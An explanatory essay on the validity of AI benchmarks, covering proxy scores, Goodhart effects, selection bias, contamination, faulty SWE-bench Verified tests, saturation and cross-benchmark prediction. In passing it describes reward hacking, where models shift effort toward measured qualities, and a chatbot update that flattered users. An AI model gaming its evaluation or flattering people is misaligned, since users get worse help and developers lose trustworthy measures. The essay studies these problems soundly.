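Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that adding tasks to a narrow benchmark cannot turn it into a measure of general ability. They compared benchmarks presented as general to a museum in a Sesame Street book that supposedly holds everything in the world. After walking through its rooms, the Muppet Grover opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. A benchmark has the same problem, because no finite set of tasks can cover everything.

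A benchmark's finite size doesn't by itself prevent it from representing a much larger set of tasks. Opinion pollsters learn a good deal about millions of people by questioning about a thousand, because they draw their sample from a population they can define. Raji and colleagues make a stronger argument about how researchers choose tasks. GLUE's developers collected 30 proposals for their well-known set of language tasks through an informal survey of colleagues, then dropped some for reasons such as licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. Nobody had defined the population of language tasks that the remaining ones were supposed to represent.

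A company with a chatbot is in a better position than the makers of GLUE. It only has to measure usefulness to the people who use its product, not general ability, and it has a record of what they ask. OpenAI's newer method of replaying recent conversations uses this kind of record. But even with a representative sample of requests, the company still has to decide how to score the replies, and many of the failures that Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) describe in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* arise in scoring.

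Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which systems did well on standard measures but disappointed in use. They sort the failures into three types. In proxy displacement, an easy measurement replaces the quality people care about. A coding assistant may pass its unit tests and still write insecure code, as happened in about 40% of the solutions in one of their cases. Temporal collapse means mistaking performance in the moment for lasting ability, for instance when students finish more exercises with a chatbot but learn no more. Distributional concealment occurs when a good average hides bad results for some group of users.

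Mondal and Bhardwaj illustrate the difference with an invented company that is considering a coding assistant for 5,000 engineers. The tool has a pass@k score of 89%, and engineers close tickets 32% faster with it. In an imagined measurement of how the tool changes what people can do, it scores +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors, whose own skills decline, and −0.5 for security review. The company could regret buying the tool even though the benchmark result was correct.

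These categories are a useful checklist, but the cases can't show how often good scores mislead, because Mondal and Bhardwaj selected them as examples of the problem. Several of the systems were not generative AI, including a risk score for criminal sentencing and a hospital model that missed 67% of sepsis cases.

### When the score leaves something out

An example with invented numbers shows how a partial score can point in the wrong direction. Suppose that

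usefulness = 0.7 × correctness + 0.3 × behaviour

with both qualities marked out of 100, and that a company's test suite measures only correctness. An update adds 2 points of correctness and costs 10 points of behaviour. The suite shows a gain of 2 points, but usefulness changes by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6. Correctness would have to rise by about 4.3 points just to make up for the loss. More questions of the same kind would not help, since they would only measure the gain of 2 points more precisely.

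The omission would do no harm if behaviour stayed the same or improved along with correctness. Training can make this less likely. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang treat a model as dividing a fixed amount of effort among several qualities. Its behaviour depends partly on the evaluation, with weight λ, and partly on what the developers want, with weight 1 − λ. A quality with true importance w that the evaluation omits therefore has an effective weight of (1 − λ)w, while every measured quality gets extra weight. Wang and Huang prove that the omitted qualities get no more effort than they should, and normally less.

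The proof shows that some usefulness is lost, but the loss may be small. We can use the weights from the example above, set λ to one half, let the evaluation give correctness its proper weight of 0.7, and assume that each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. Behaviour's share of the effort then falls from about 16% to about 4%, but total usefulness is only about 2% below its maximum. This loss is relative to an ideal division of effort, not to the previous version of the model, so a more capable new model might still improve on every quality, including those that nobody measures.

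In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) found that optimizing an incomplete measure for long enough can leave a system's designers worse off than when they started. Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, all of which compete for users' limited attention. The designers tell the system to maximize only the first two because the others are hard to measure. The total value to the designers rises at first, then falls below its starting point. The same happens with any other pair of goals. Under less pessimistic assumptions, or if the designers revise the measure at intervals, they can end up better off. Revising it requires someone to notice what the system is neglecting, and a vibe check is one way to do that.

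### When developers pick the highest score

A score can mislead even if it leaves out no particular quality, because it is imprecise and developers choose the model that scores best. Suppose there are 20 candidate versions, and that score and usefulness are each measured on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If both follow a normal distribution and their correlation is r, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87, and the winner's expected usefulness will be about 1.87r. That is 1.68 if r is 0.9, 0.93 if r is 0.5, and 0.37 if r is 0.2. A candidate picked at random would have an expected usefulness of 0.

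Even a weak proxy is better than choosing at random, but the winner will usually be less impressive than its score, because its lead is partly luck or skill at something irrelevant. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drafting basketball players by height alone, where the tallest candidate is probably good but probably not the best. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) calculates that if a score is the sum of true ability and unrelated noise, then on average only a fraction r² of the winner's lead in points is real, where r is the correlation between score and ability. If r is 0.5, that fraction is a quarter. OpenAI's April update had gone through this kind of selection.

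These calculations treat r as fixed, but training towards a score can lower r. People usually call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms. In one of its examples, students' results on two tests agree partly because some students are better at taking tests in general. If their teacher trains everyone in test technique, that shared cause changes and the results will probably agree less. With chatbots, informative answers may tend to be long, so a score that favours longer answers works reasonably well until developers train on it. Then, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains, the answers can get longer without getting better.

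The scores may not show the damage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that usefulness has a variance of 1 among 20 candidates, and that the irrelevant part of their scores has a variance of 0.25. Then r = 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, and the winner's expected usefulness is 1.67. Now suppose developers train some candidates much harder than others on material that resembles the test, which raises the variance of the irrelevant part to 3. The correlation falls to 1/√4, or 0.5. The winner's expected lead in points rises from 2.1 to 3.7, while its expected usefulness falls to 0.93. A developer who saw only the scores would think the winner in the second case was the better model.

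How bad this gets depends on how extreme the errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if errors follow a normal distribution, the correlation between score and goal weakens very slowly as the group of top scorers gets smaller. If huge errors are more common than in a normal distribution, the correlation among the top scorers can become negative, in which case pushing for a higher score does harm. The paper's rough rule for such cases is that, with a correlation of 0.9, one should take at least the top 49%. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data, might produce errors of this kind, since a model that has memorized the answers can gain far more than one that makes lucky guesses. The theorem does not show how often that happens.

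### When only the leaders are compared

A benchmark may predict usefulness very well across all models but be little help to a buyer comparing the best five. Examiners call this restricted range. Austrian medical schools select students by an entrance examination, and *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) explains why such an examination seems to predict success poorly. Only those who passed go on to study, and their marks are all high, so the differences between their marks are small compared with everything else that affects their progress.

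They give a formula, due to the psychologist Thorndike, for working back from the correlation among admitted students to the correlation among all applicants. Turned round, it predicts the correlation within the selected group:

r among the leaders = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation across everyone, and u is the standard deviation of scores among the leaders divided by the standard deviation of scores across everyone. If r is 0.9 across all models and the leaders' scores have a fifth of the overall spread, so u is 0.2, then the top of the fraction is 0.18, the bottom is √0.2224, or about 0.47, and the correlation among the leaders is about 0.38. On the same assumptions, the leaders' usefulness still has about 47% of the spread across all models. Models with almost identical benchmark scores can therefore differ a good deal in how much they help people.

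The formula assumes that usefulness rises in a straight line with the score and that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere. Saturation breaks the first assumption, because when leading models all score near the maximum, they can keep improving with little room for their scores to rise. The true correlation among the leaders may then be even lower than the formula predicts.

Restricted range also cannot explain every disagreement among similar models, since it weakens a correlation but never reverses it. *BenchScope* (2026) compared scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Across a wide range of model sizes, the two scores had a correlation of about +0.5, because larger models generally did better on both. Among models of 14 to 35 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), the correlation was about −0.68.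 One possible explanation is that developers of similar-sized models improve one ability at the expense of the other.

### A crude score may still beat the alternatives

Defenders of benchmarks can accept all of this and reply that a proxy only has to rank the options better than any other method the developer could practically use, even if it is inaccurate. Raji and colleagues, who are critical of general benchmarks, say they do not deny the usefulness of benchmarks, and their own history of the field supports the defenders. Speech and translation researchers got experimental results about twice a year until they shared tasks and scoring rules, after which they could test an idea every hour. Salaudeen and colleagues add that training methods that raise scores on several benchmarks also tend to help on new tasks.

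The selection calculation shows how much speed can matter. Suppose a quick score has a correlation of only 0.5 with usefulness but can cover all 20 candidates, while expert testers reach 0.8 but have time for only three candidates picked at random. Choosing by the score yields an expected usefulness of 0.93. The highest of three expert ratings is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing by the experts' ratings yields 0.8 × 0.85, or about 0.68. The score does better, despite being less accurate, because it covers more candidates. If the score first picks the top three and the experts then choose among those, the result is about 1.3, provided that the experts' errors are unrelated to the score's errors.

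Defenders of benchmarks can also point to restricted range. A score that correlates weakly with usefulness among the leading models may still be very good at rejecting weak ones. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it ranks the people who passed.

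This defence is convincing for the early stages of development, when engineers have many candidates and little time. It is weaker at release, because the company then has to compare the winner with the version people already use. If the same training changes made all 20 candidates flatter their users, the score could rank them correctly and the best could still be worse than the model it replaced.

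## Audits of what benchmarks contain and measure

The largest audit of AI benchmarks is *Measuring what Matters*, which Andrew Bean of Oxford University and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They started with about 46,000 papers from six leading conferences, filtered them by keyword, then with a language model and finally by hand, and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then answered a fixed list of questions about each paper.

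Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the quality they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain-language request. Constructed tasks, such as one benchmark's questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe, were much more common.

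Only 17.1% of the benchmarks had any items sampled at random from a defined set of possible tasks. More than half used some targeted sampling, which is also systematic because items are deliberately picked to cover a defined range. The weakest method is to take whatever questions are at hand, and 12.3% relied on it entirely. For example, AIME is a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that work out neatly. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it handles awkward numbers.

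These figures describe what authors reported, and a benchmark can be better than the paper about it. The reviewers also had to use their judgement, and when two read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of the most prominent. It did find GSM8K generally valid for grade-school maths, though contamination had probably raised scores over time.

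### How far a score moves by chance

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. This matters for release decisions, because the differences between two versions of a model are often small. A benchmark's questions are a sample, and a different sample of the same difficulty would produce a slightly different score. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

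SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The difference between two independent runs has the errors of both, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or about 2.5 points. If the new version scores 77%, a manager could reasonably dismiss the drop as noise, because a drop of 3 points or more would occur about one time in eight even if nothing had changed. With this method, a 3-point drop would reach the usual threshold of statistical significance only on a test of nearly 1,400 questions.

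Developers can do much better by giving both versions the same questions and comparing the answers pair by pair. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, then drop out of the calculation. Suppose the old version alone solves 30 of the 500 questions and the new version alone solves 15. The difference is still 3 points, but its standard error is √(45 − 15²/500) / 500, or about 1.3 points, so the drop would be hard to attribute to chance. The gain shrinks as the two versions disagree more often. If they disagreed on 105 questions, the standard error would be about 2 points and the drop would again be inconclusive.

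Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a matched design of this kind in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, with the same 100 questions for every model and condition. Matching also lets engineers read the 30 questions that the old version got right and the new version got wrong. It doesn't remove the randomness in a model's own answers, so it is worth asking each question several times.

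### Contamination

A more precise score doesn't help if the benchmark's questions were in the model's training data. Developers usually look for this contamination by searching the training data for long strings of text that also occur in the benchmark. OpenAI looked for runs of 13 matching words or word fragments for GPT-3, and for matching strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. These searches find copied questions but miss reworded ones.

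In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how many close equivalents of benchmark questions remain in training data. They used Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then found the training texts closest to each benchmark question. A language model judged whether learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other, and if so, the researchers called the pair semantic duplicates. For example, one problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained another function that does this.

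They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of Codeforces programming contest problems. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found ordinary copying in one of Olmo 3's training sets, which contained at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic test on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since corrected the error.

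The Codeforces figure is less certain than the MBPP one. The researchers checked 100 candidates per problem in each training set, and in validation the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. At that rate, most problems would have at least one false duplicate. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors. Still, when the researchers looked only at the closest match for each problem, the share of Codeforces problems with a duplicate was 28%. But they searched only 1% of the data from Olmo 3's first stage of training, so they will have missed some duplicates.

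To measure how much duplicates raise a score, Spiesberger and colleagues trained three small models on 10,000 examples. In some runs, they replaced 500 of the examples with reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Those models also did better on the other half of MuSR, by 10 to 11 points compared with models trained on clean data. Holding back some of a benchmark's questions may therefore not reveal the problem, because training on the rest also improves scores on the held-back questions. The researchers call the number of duplicates realistic, but they estimated it from a different benchmark, MBPP, and found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. The experiment shows what that many duplicates would do, though real training data probably never contained that many from MuSR.

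It is also debatable whether a semantic duplicate of an MBPP problem should count as contamination. Flattening a list is a common programming task, and a model that learned it from other people's code is just as useful to the next person who needs it. When the researchers trained a model on duplicates of MBPP problems, its score on HumanEval also rose, from 55% to 67%, which looks more like learning to program than learning the test. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the general objection that developers may just be trying to include every common task in the training data. Contamination harms users when it raises a model's score without improving its performance on related tasks. This may have happened with MuSR, where the model did not improve on a second detective-story test, although it was close to guessing on that test anyway.

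Most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders look for signs of contamination in a model's behaviour. Estimates vary widely by method. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) checked 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. A web search found 13.8% of the questions online with their answers. The researchers then hid a word of each question, or one of its wrong options, and asked six models to supply it. This test flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions as contaminated.

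The second figure is probably much too high, because the researchers assumed that a model without prior exposure would almost never find the missing word. People can often fill a gap in a sentence they have never seen, and language models are extremely good at it. The researchers also reworded 100 questions to describe things without naming them, and average accuracy fell by 7 points. But this rewording can make a question harder even for someone who has never seen the original, as when "Napoleon" becomes "the emperor who lost at Waterloo". One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, scored 29% on the original questions, barely better than guessing among four options. This is so low for a strong model that the researchers' program may have misread its answers.

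Song and colleagues looked for contamination by having a model rewrite questions badly, leaving out information and adding irrelevant material, before answering them. Several models sometimes did better on the damaged versions than on faithful ones. The researchers think scattered clues led the models to recall the original questions. But the damaged condition also often combined several rewrites of each question, and seeing more than one version may have helped. Their more cautious conclusion, that two similar scores can deserve different degrees of confidence, doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

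### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

Questions can also be wrong, and the best-documented case is a benchmark that experts had already checked. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the unrepaired code, and must write a fix that passes tests it never sees. Those tests come from the repair made by the project's own programmers. Some of them were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500 good ones as SWE-bench Verified. Most AI companies then reported scores on it when they released a model.

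OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible for the slow progress. It selected the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

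In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions over details of how they were written. One problem asks for a change to how a program draws diagrams. Its tests require a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the problem, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the problem had not asked for. One such problem is based on a repair to a mathematics library that dealt with three separate reports, but the benchmark gives the model only one of the reports and tests for all three.

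A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 faulty ones would score about 83.6%, so the leading models were already near the highest score they could reach without having memorized the original repairs. OpenAI found signs of such memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the problem did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning stated that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about the benchmark. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, reproduced details of the problem and its official solution. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

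OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, now puts the label "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI's evidence that models remember solutions consists of striking examples, and the company does not say for how many of the 500 problems a model could recall the solution. The audit also covered only problems that a model had trouble with. Checking those problems is a good way to find tests that reject correct code, but it will mostly miss tests that accept bad code, because a model passes those. Even when a test is fair, the project's maintainers might not accept a change that passes it.

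### Saturation

SWE-bench Verified stopped separating the best models partly because of its faults, but sound benchmarks saturate too. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and classed 29 as highly saturated. They compared the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models' scores on each leaderboard with the statistical uncertainty of that gap. If the gap is small by comparison, the benchmark no longer reliably separates the top models.

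The number 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculated uncertainty. They used the square root of the number of questions, rather than the number itself, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. For a benchmark of 500 questions with scores near 80%, this makes the standard error of a difference about 12 points instead of 2.5. Such a benchmark counts as highly saturated if the top five models are within about 7 points of one another, compared with 1.5 points under the ordinary formula. The researchers checked this choice and found that it hardly affected the ranking of benchmarks, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring category.

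Their comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than the total. Benchmarks with more questions and those written by experts were less saturated. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, but the trend was weak. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news because it may mean models have mastered the task. GSM8K is probably an example. A company can still use such a benchmark to check that an update has not damaged an old skill, but it can't use a score of 99% to show that the update is more useful than the previous version.

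### Work that no benchmark covers

A benchmark may be excellent and still test work that few people do. In October 2026, Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compared 29 benchmarks with a US government list of 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks. A language model matched each benchmark question to the tasks it resembled, and Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five questions matched it. The benchmarks covered 924 tasks, about 5% of the total, and 208 occupations had at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

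Benchmarks are more likely to cover occupations with a large total wage bill. They cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, even though AI could affect both kinds of work to a similar degree. Only 12 of the 89 occupations in the healthcare practitioner group have any coverage.

Mercor sells evaluations and training data to AI laboratories and other companies, so it could profit from supplying the benchmarks its map shows are missing. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, published a month after the map, its chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), announced $750 million in new investment and wrote that every job will need its own AI agents. Mercor acknowledges that it chose the 29 benchmarks itself, left out saturated ones, and capped the number for each group of occupations, all of which could lower the estimate of coverage.

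Academic studies also find a gap, but it looks smaller. *AI Agents for Human Work* reports that benchmarks for agents concentrate on programming, while 92.4% of employment is in other fields. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* reports that the benchmarks in an academic study together covered 56.5% of work activities. GDPval, a set of realistic work assignments from 44 occupations, covered the most of any single benchmark, at 47.8%. Work activities are broader than Mercor's tasks, and one benchmark question can count as covering a whole activity, so much of the difference probably comes from how coverage is counted.

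None of these percentages measures how well a chatbot company's own tests cover its product. Many American working hours are spent on physical work that nobody expects a chatbot to do. Mercor also excluded benchmarks that only have a model answer questions or give advice, which is the kind of help the café owner wanted when she asked about her business plan. A company would do better to draw the same kind of map using its users' requests instead of the list of occupations.

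### How much can be repaired

Most people who find these faults want to improve benchmarks rather than reduce their number. *Measuring what Matters* recommends private questions, proper sampling and statistical tests. It also recommends an error analysis, in which researchers read the wrong answers to see whether models failed for the intended reason. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest reporting a second benchmark from the same field, so that a gain on only one looks suspicious. Another remedy is to use new questions, as the MathArena researchers already do by taking theirs from new competitions.

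Some repairs clearly help. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found that contamination was rarer and milder and that no model could recite a complete solution. Private questions can also change which model ranks higher. Mercor wrote new private tasks in the style of GDPval and tested leading models on both sets. Claude Opus 5 fell from 85.6% on the public tasks to 62.9% on the private ones, while Claude Fable 5 fell only from 78.6% to 65.3%, which put it ahead of Opus 5. The new tasks may just be harder. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* also lists only 132 private tasks, which implies a standard error of roughly 4 points, so the new order of those two models is uncertain, but the 9.4-point difference between their drops is harder to dismiss.

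SWE-bench Verified was itself a corrected version of an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. Three engineers had approved every problem, and about one in six still turned out to be faulty. OpenAI could discover this, and outsiders could check the examples it gave, because the benchmark was public. When questions are private, outsiders can't check them, and a buyer has to trust whoever wrote them. When questions are replaced, this year's score is comparable with last year's only if the new questions are equally hard.

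Repairing a benchmark also fixes only the questions that somebody thought to ask. Even an error analysis of OpenAI's maths and coding tests would not have exposed GPT-4o's flattery, because wrong answers on those tests don't show how the model talks to someone with a bad business idea.

A list of faults doesn't show how misleading a benchmark is. SWE-bench Verified had the same unfair tests in 2024, when OpenAI considered it a strong signal of progress. A problem that every model fails lowers all the scores equally and doesn't change the ranking, so the faults did little harm until the leading models had solved almost all the other problems.

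## What benchmark scores do predict across models

The scientific case for benchmarks depends mostly on how they rank models. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes this case in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and agrees with all the usual complaints about them, including that they narrow research, reward gaming and transfer poorly to the real world. But competition for higher scores has been the main way the field advanced, so he thinks anyone who believes that AI has progressed must accept that benchmarks have, in some sense, worked.

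Statisticians advise researchers to lock test data away, because someone who keeps checking a model against the same test will eventually tune it to the test's quirks. Machine learning researchers made the mistake of ignoring this advice and put their test data online. More than 15,000 papers have reported results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, such as frogs and trucks.

Models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10 as on the far larger ImageNet, and the ImageNet order carries over to many other datasets. Researchers built one dataset, ImageNot, from noisy web images to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. The main ImageNet-era designs ranked in the same order when trained on it from scratch. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets, so Hardt regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

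He does not extend this finding to chatbots. The ImageNet researchers trained every design on the same pictures, while each language model learns from different and mostly secret data, so a worse model may score higher because it trained on more material resembling the test. Language benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, which can be unstable. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average place on three tasks. Model A comes first on two tasks and second on the third, model B does the reverse, and A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weak models then join, and both place between B and A on the third task. A drops to fourth there, its average becomes 2, and B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed.

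### Predicting many scores from a few

Language model scores still follow a strong common pattern across benchmarks. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They found scores for fewer than a quarter of the model-benchmark pairs, since nobody runs every model on every test. Their method, BenchPress, predicts the missing scores much as a film service predicts how a viewer will rate a film she hasn't seen.

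For each gap, BenchPress starts from the average score and adjusts it for how strong the model is and how hard the benchmark is. It then adds a correction for the particular pairing:

correction = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The two u's describe the model and the two v's describe the benchmark, and the program picks the values that best fit the known scores. A model that is unusually good at coding would get a positive correction on coding tests. The calculation uses a stretched scale, log(s / (100 − s)), on which the step from 98% to 99% is far larger than the step from 50% to 51%.

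When Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested the method by hiding half of each model's known scores, the median prediction error was 4.6 points. They then searched for a small set of benchmarks from which to predict the rest, and chose GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. With those five, the median error was 3.93 points. That figure somewhat understates the error, because they chose the five using the same table and counted the known scores as perfect predictions. The average model in the table has 31 scores, so up to a sixth of its "predictions" could be known scores.

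A harder trial predicted scores for 27 models, using only data from models released before each one. With five known scores per model, the median error was 4.83 points, again counting the known scores as perfect. This is still good enough for a rough estimate of a new model's score on a test before paying to run it.

The predictions work because most tests share a common factor. Scores rise with this factor on all 133 benchmarks in the completed table, and on 131 when only the reported scores are used. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 rank near the top on it, and models with a billion parameters rank at the bottom. Psychologists see the same pattern in intelligence tests, where people who do well on one kind of question tend to do well on the others. A second, weaker factor separates coding and long documents from competition maths and web search.

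In parts of the table without gaps, the common factor alone explained 78% to 90% of the variation among models. Those parts are small, and one covers only six models on 13 benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite a similar result from a larger sample. In Ilić and Gignac (2024), one factor explained 85% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. The pattern also appears within a single field. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), one component explained 95% of the variation on 23 cybersecurity tasks, although with only ten models.

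A developer choosing between two models cares more about which one scores higher than about the exact scores. BenchPress put pairs of models in the right order on a benchmark 83.8% of the time, and 92.1% of the time when their true scores were at least five points apart. The number of pairs in each group implies that it was right only about 56% of the time for closer pairs, which is little better than chance. This estimate is rough because the published percentages are medians across benchmarks. A new version of a chatbot often scores within five points of the old one, so BenchPress would often be of little help in deciding whether to release it.

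Translation tests show a similar weakness. *HardMTBench* (2026) compared the rankings of 22 translation systems on general and specialist texts. The specialist rankings had a correlation of 0.88 with those from one general test and 0.78 with those from another, but the disagreements were most visible in the middle of the table, where a buyer would most need guidance. Rankings also depended on the scoring method. On the same specialist texts, one system ranked mid-table under one automatic scorer and at the top under another.

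### How much of the common factor is size

Larger language models do better at nearly everything, so scores on two tests can correlate closely even if the tests don't measure the same ability. If scores on a maths test and a story test each have a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of model size, and are otherwise unrelated, their correlation will be 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, across models of different sizes and zero among models of the same size.

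Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that earlier attempts to extract abilities from scores confused ability with size. The factor models that psychologists use don't account for an AI system's parameter count, which has no equivalent in people, so the "ability" they find is often just size. A method from computer science compresses many scores into a few components and uses them to predict results on new tasks. Its main component also tracks size, and because the method doesn't account for measurement error, it treats the quirks of particular benchmarks as real abilities.

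Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, keeps size, capability and error apart. In simplified form:

capability = a + b × log(size) + other differences between models

score = f(capabilities) + measurement error

In Kearns's new statistical model, a language model gets credit for a capability when it beats others of its size on several related tests, while a single odd result counts mostly as error. When Kearns fitted the statistical model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, the dominant factor that had represented size disappeared. The new model also fitted the data better than the psychologists' kind by measures that penalize complexity, and it predicted scores on tests outside the fitted set more accurately than the computer scientists' method.

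Developers of the leading commercial models mostly keep the models' sizes secret, so outsiders can't easily repeat this analysis on them. The analysis still suggests fairly clearly that one score is a weaker guide to another when comparing a model with its update. Differences in size are a large part of why one score predicts another, and an update usually keeps the base model, so the old and new versions are the same size. A developer might then see a reversal like the one between maths and story reasoning in *BenchScope*, which appeared only among models of similar size.

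Differences in how models are prepared for a test also affect rankings. Zhang (2026) reports on his website that 24 benchmarks ranked 61 models with an average agreement of 0.52 on Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If we ignore ties, two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order, on average. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried to remove the effect of preparation by giving every model the same extra training for a benchmark before testing it. Rankings then carried over well from one benchmark to another, and a single factor described almost the whole table of scores.

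This supports Hardt's explanation of why the old stability broke down. It also recovers the stability, but by measuring how good each model could become with practice. The café owner gets the model as it is when she asks about her business plan. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and still recommend ordinary testing for judging whether a model is ready to deploy.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

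Epoch AI uses the common factor to put models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI compares to an IQ test. The index assumes that a model's expected score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − d)))

Here C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and k is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all these values together from overlapping results, so it can compare an old model with a new one even if the old one's tests are now too easy. It fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR.

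The index's subject scores are more informative for a buyer than its overall score. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored 170 in maths, then a record, which means it did as well on maths benchmarks as one would expect of a model with an overall score of 170. In software engineering, however, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, so a company that used the overall score to choose a model for its programmers would pick the one with the lower software engineering score.

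These gaps are small. Epoch AI gives 90% confidence intervals about three to five points wide for several earlier leading models, so an overall lead of two points could be due to chance. A subject score can be based on as few as two benchmarks, which probably makes it even noisier. The six-point gap between Astra's maths and software scores is better evidence that its abilities are uneven.

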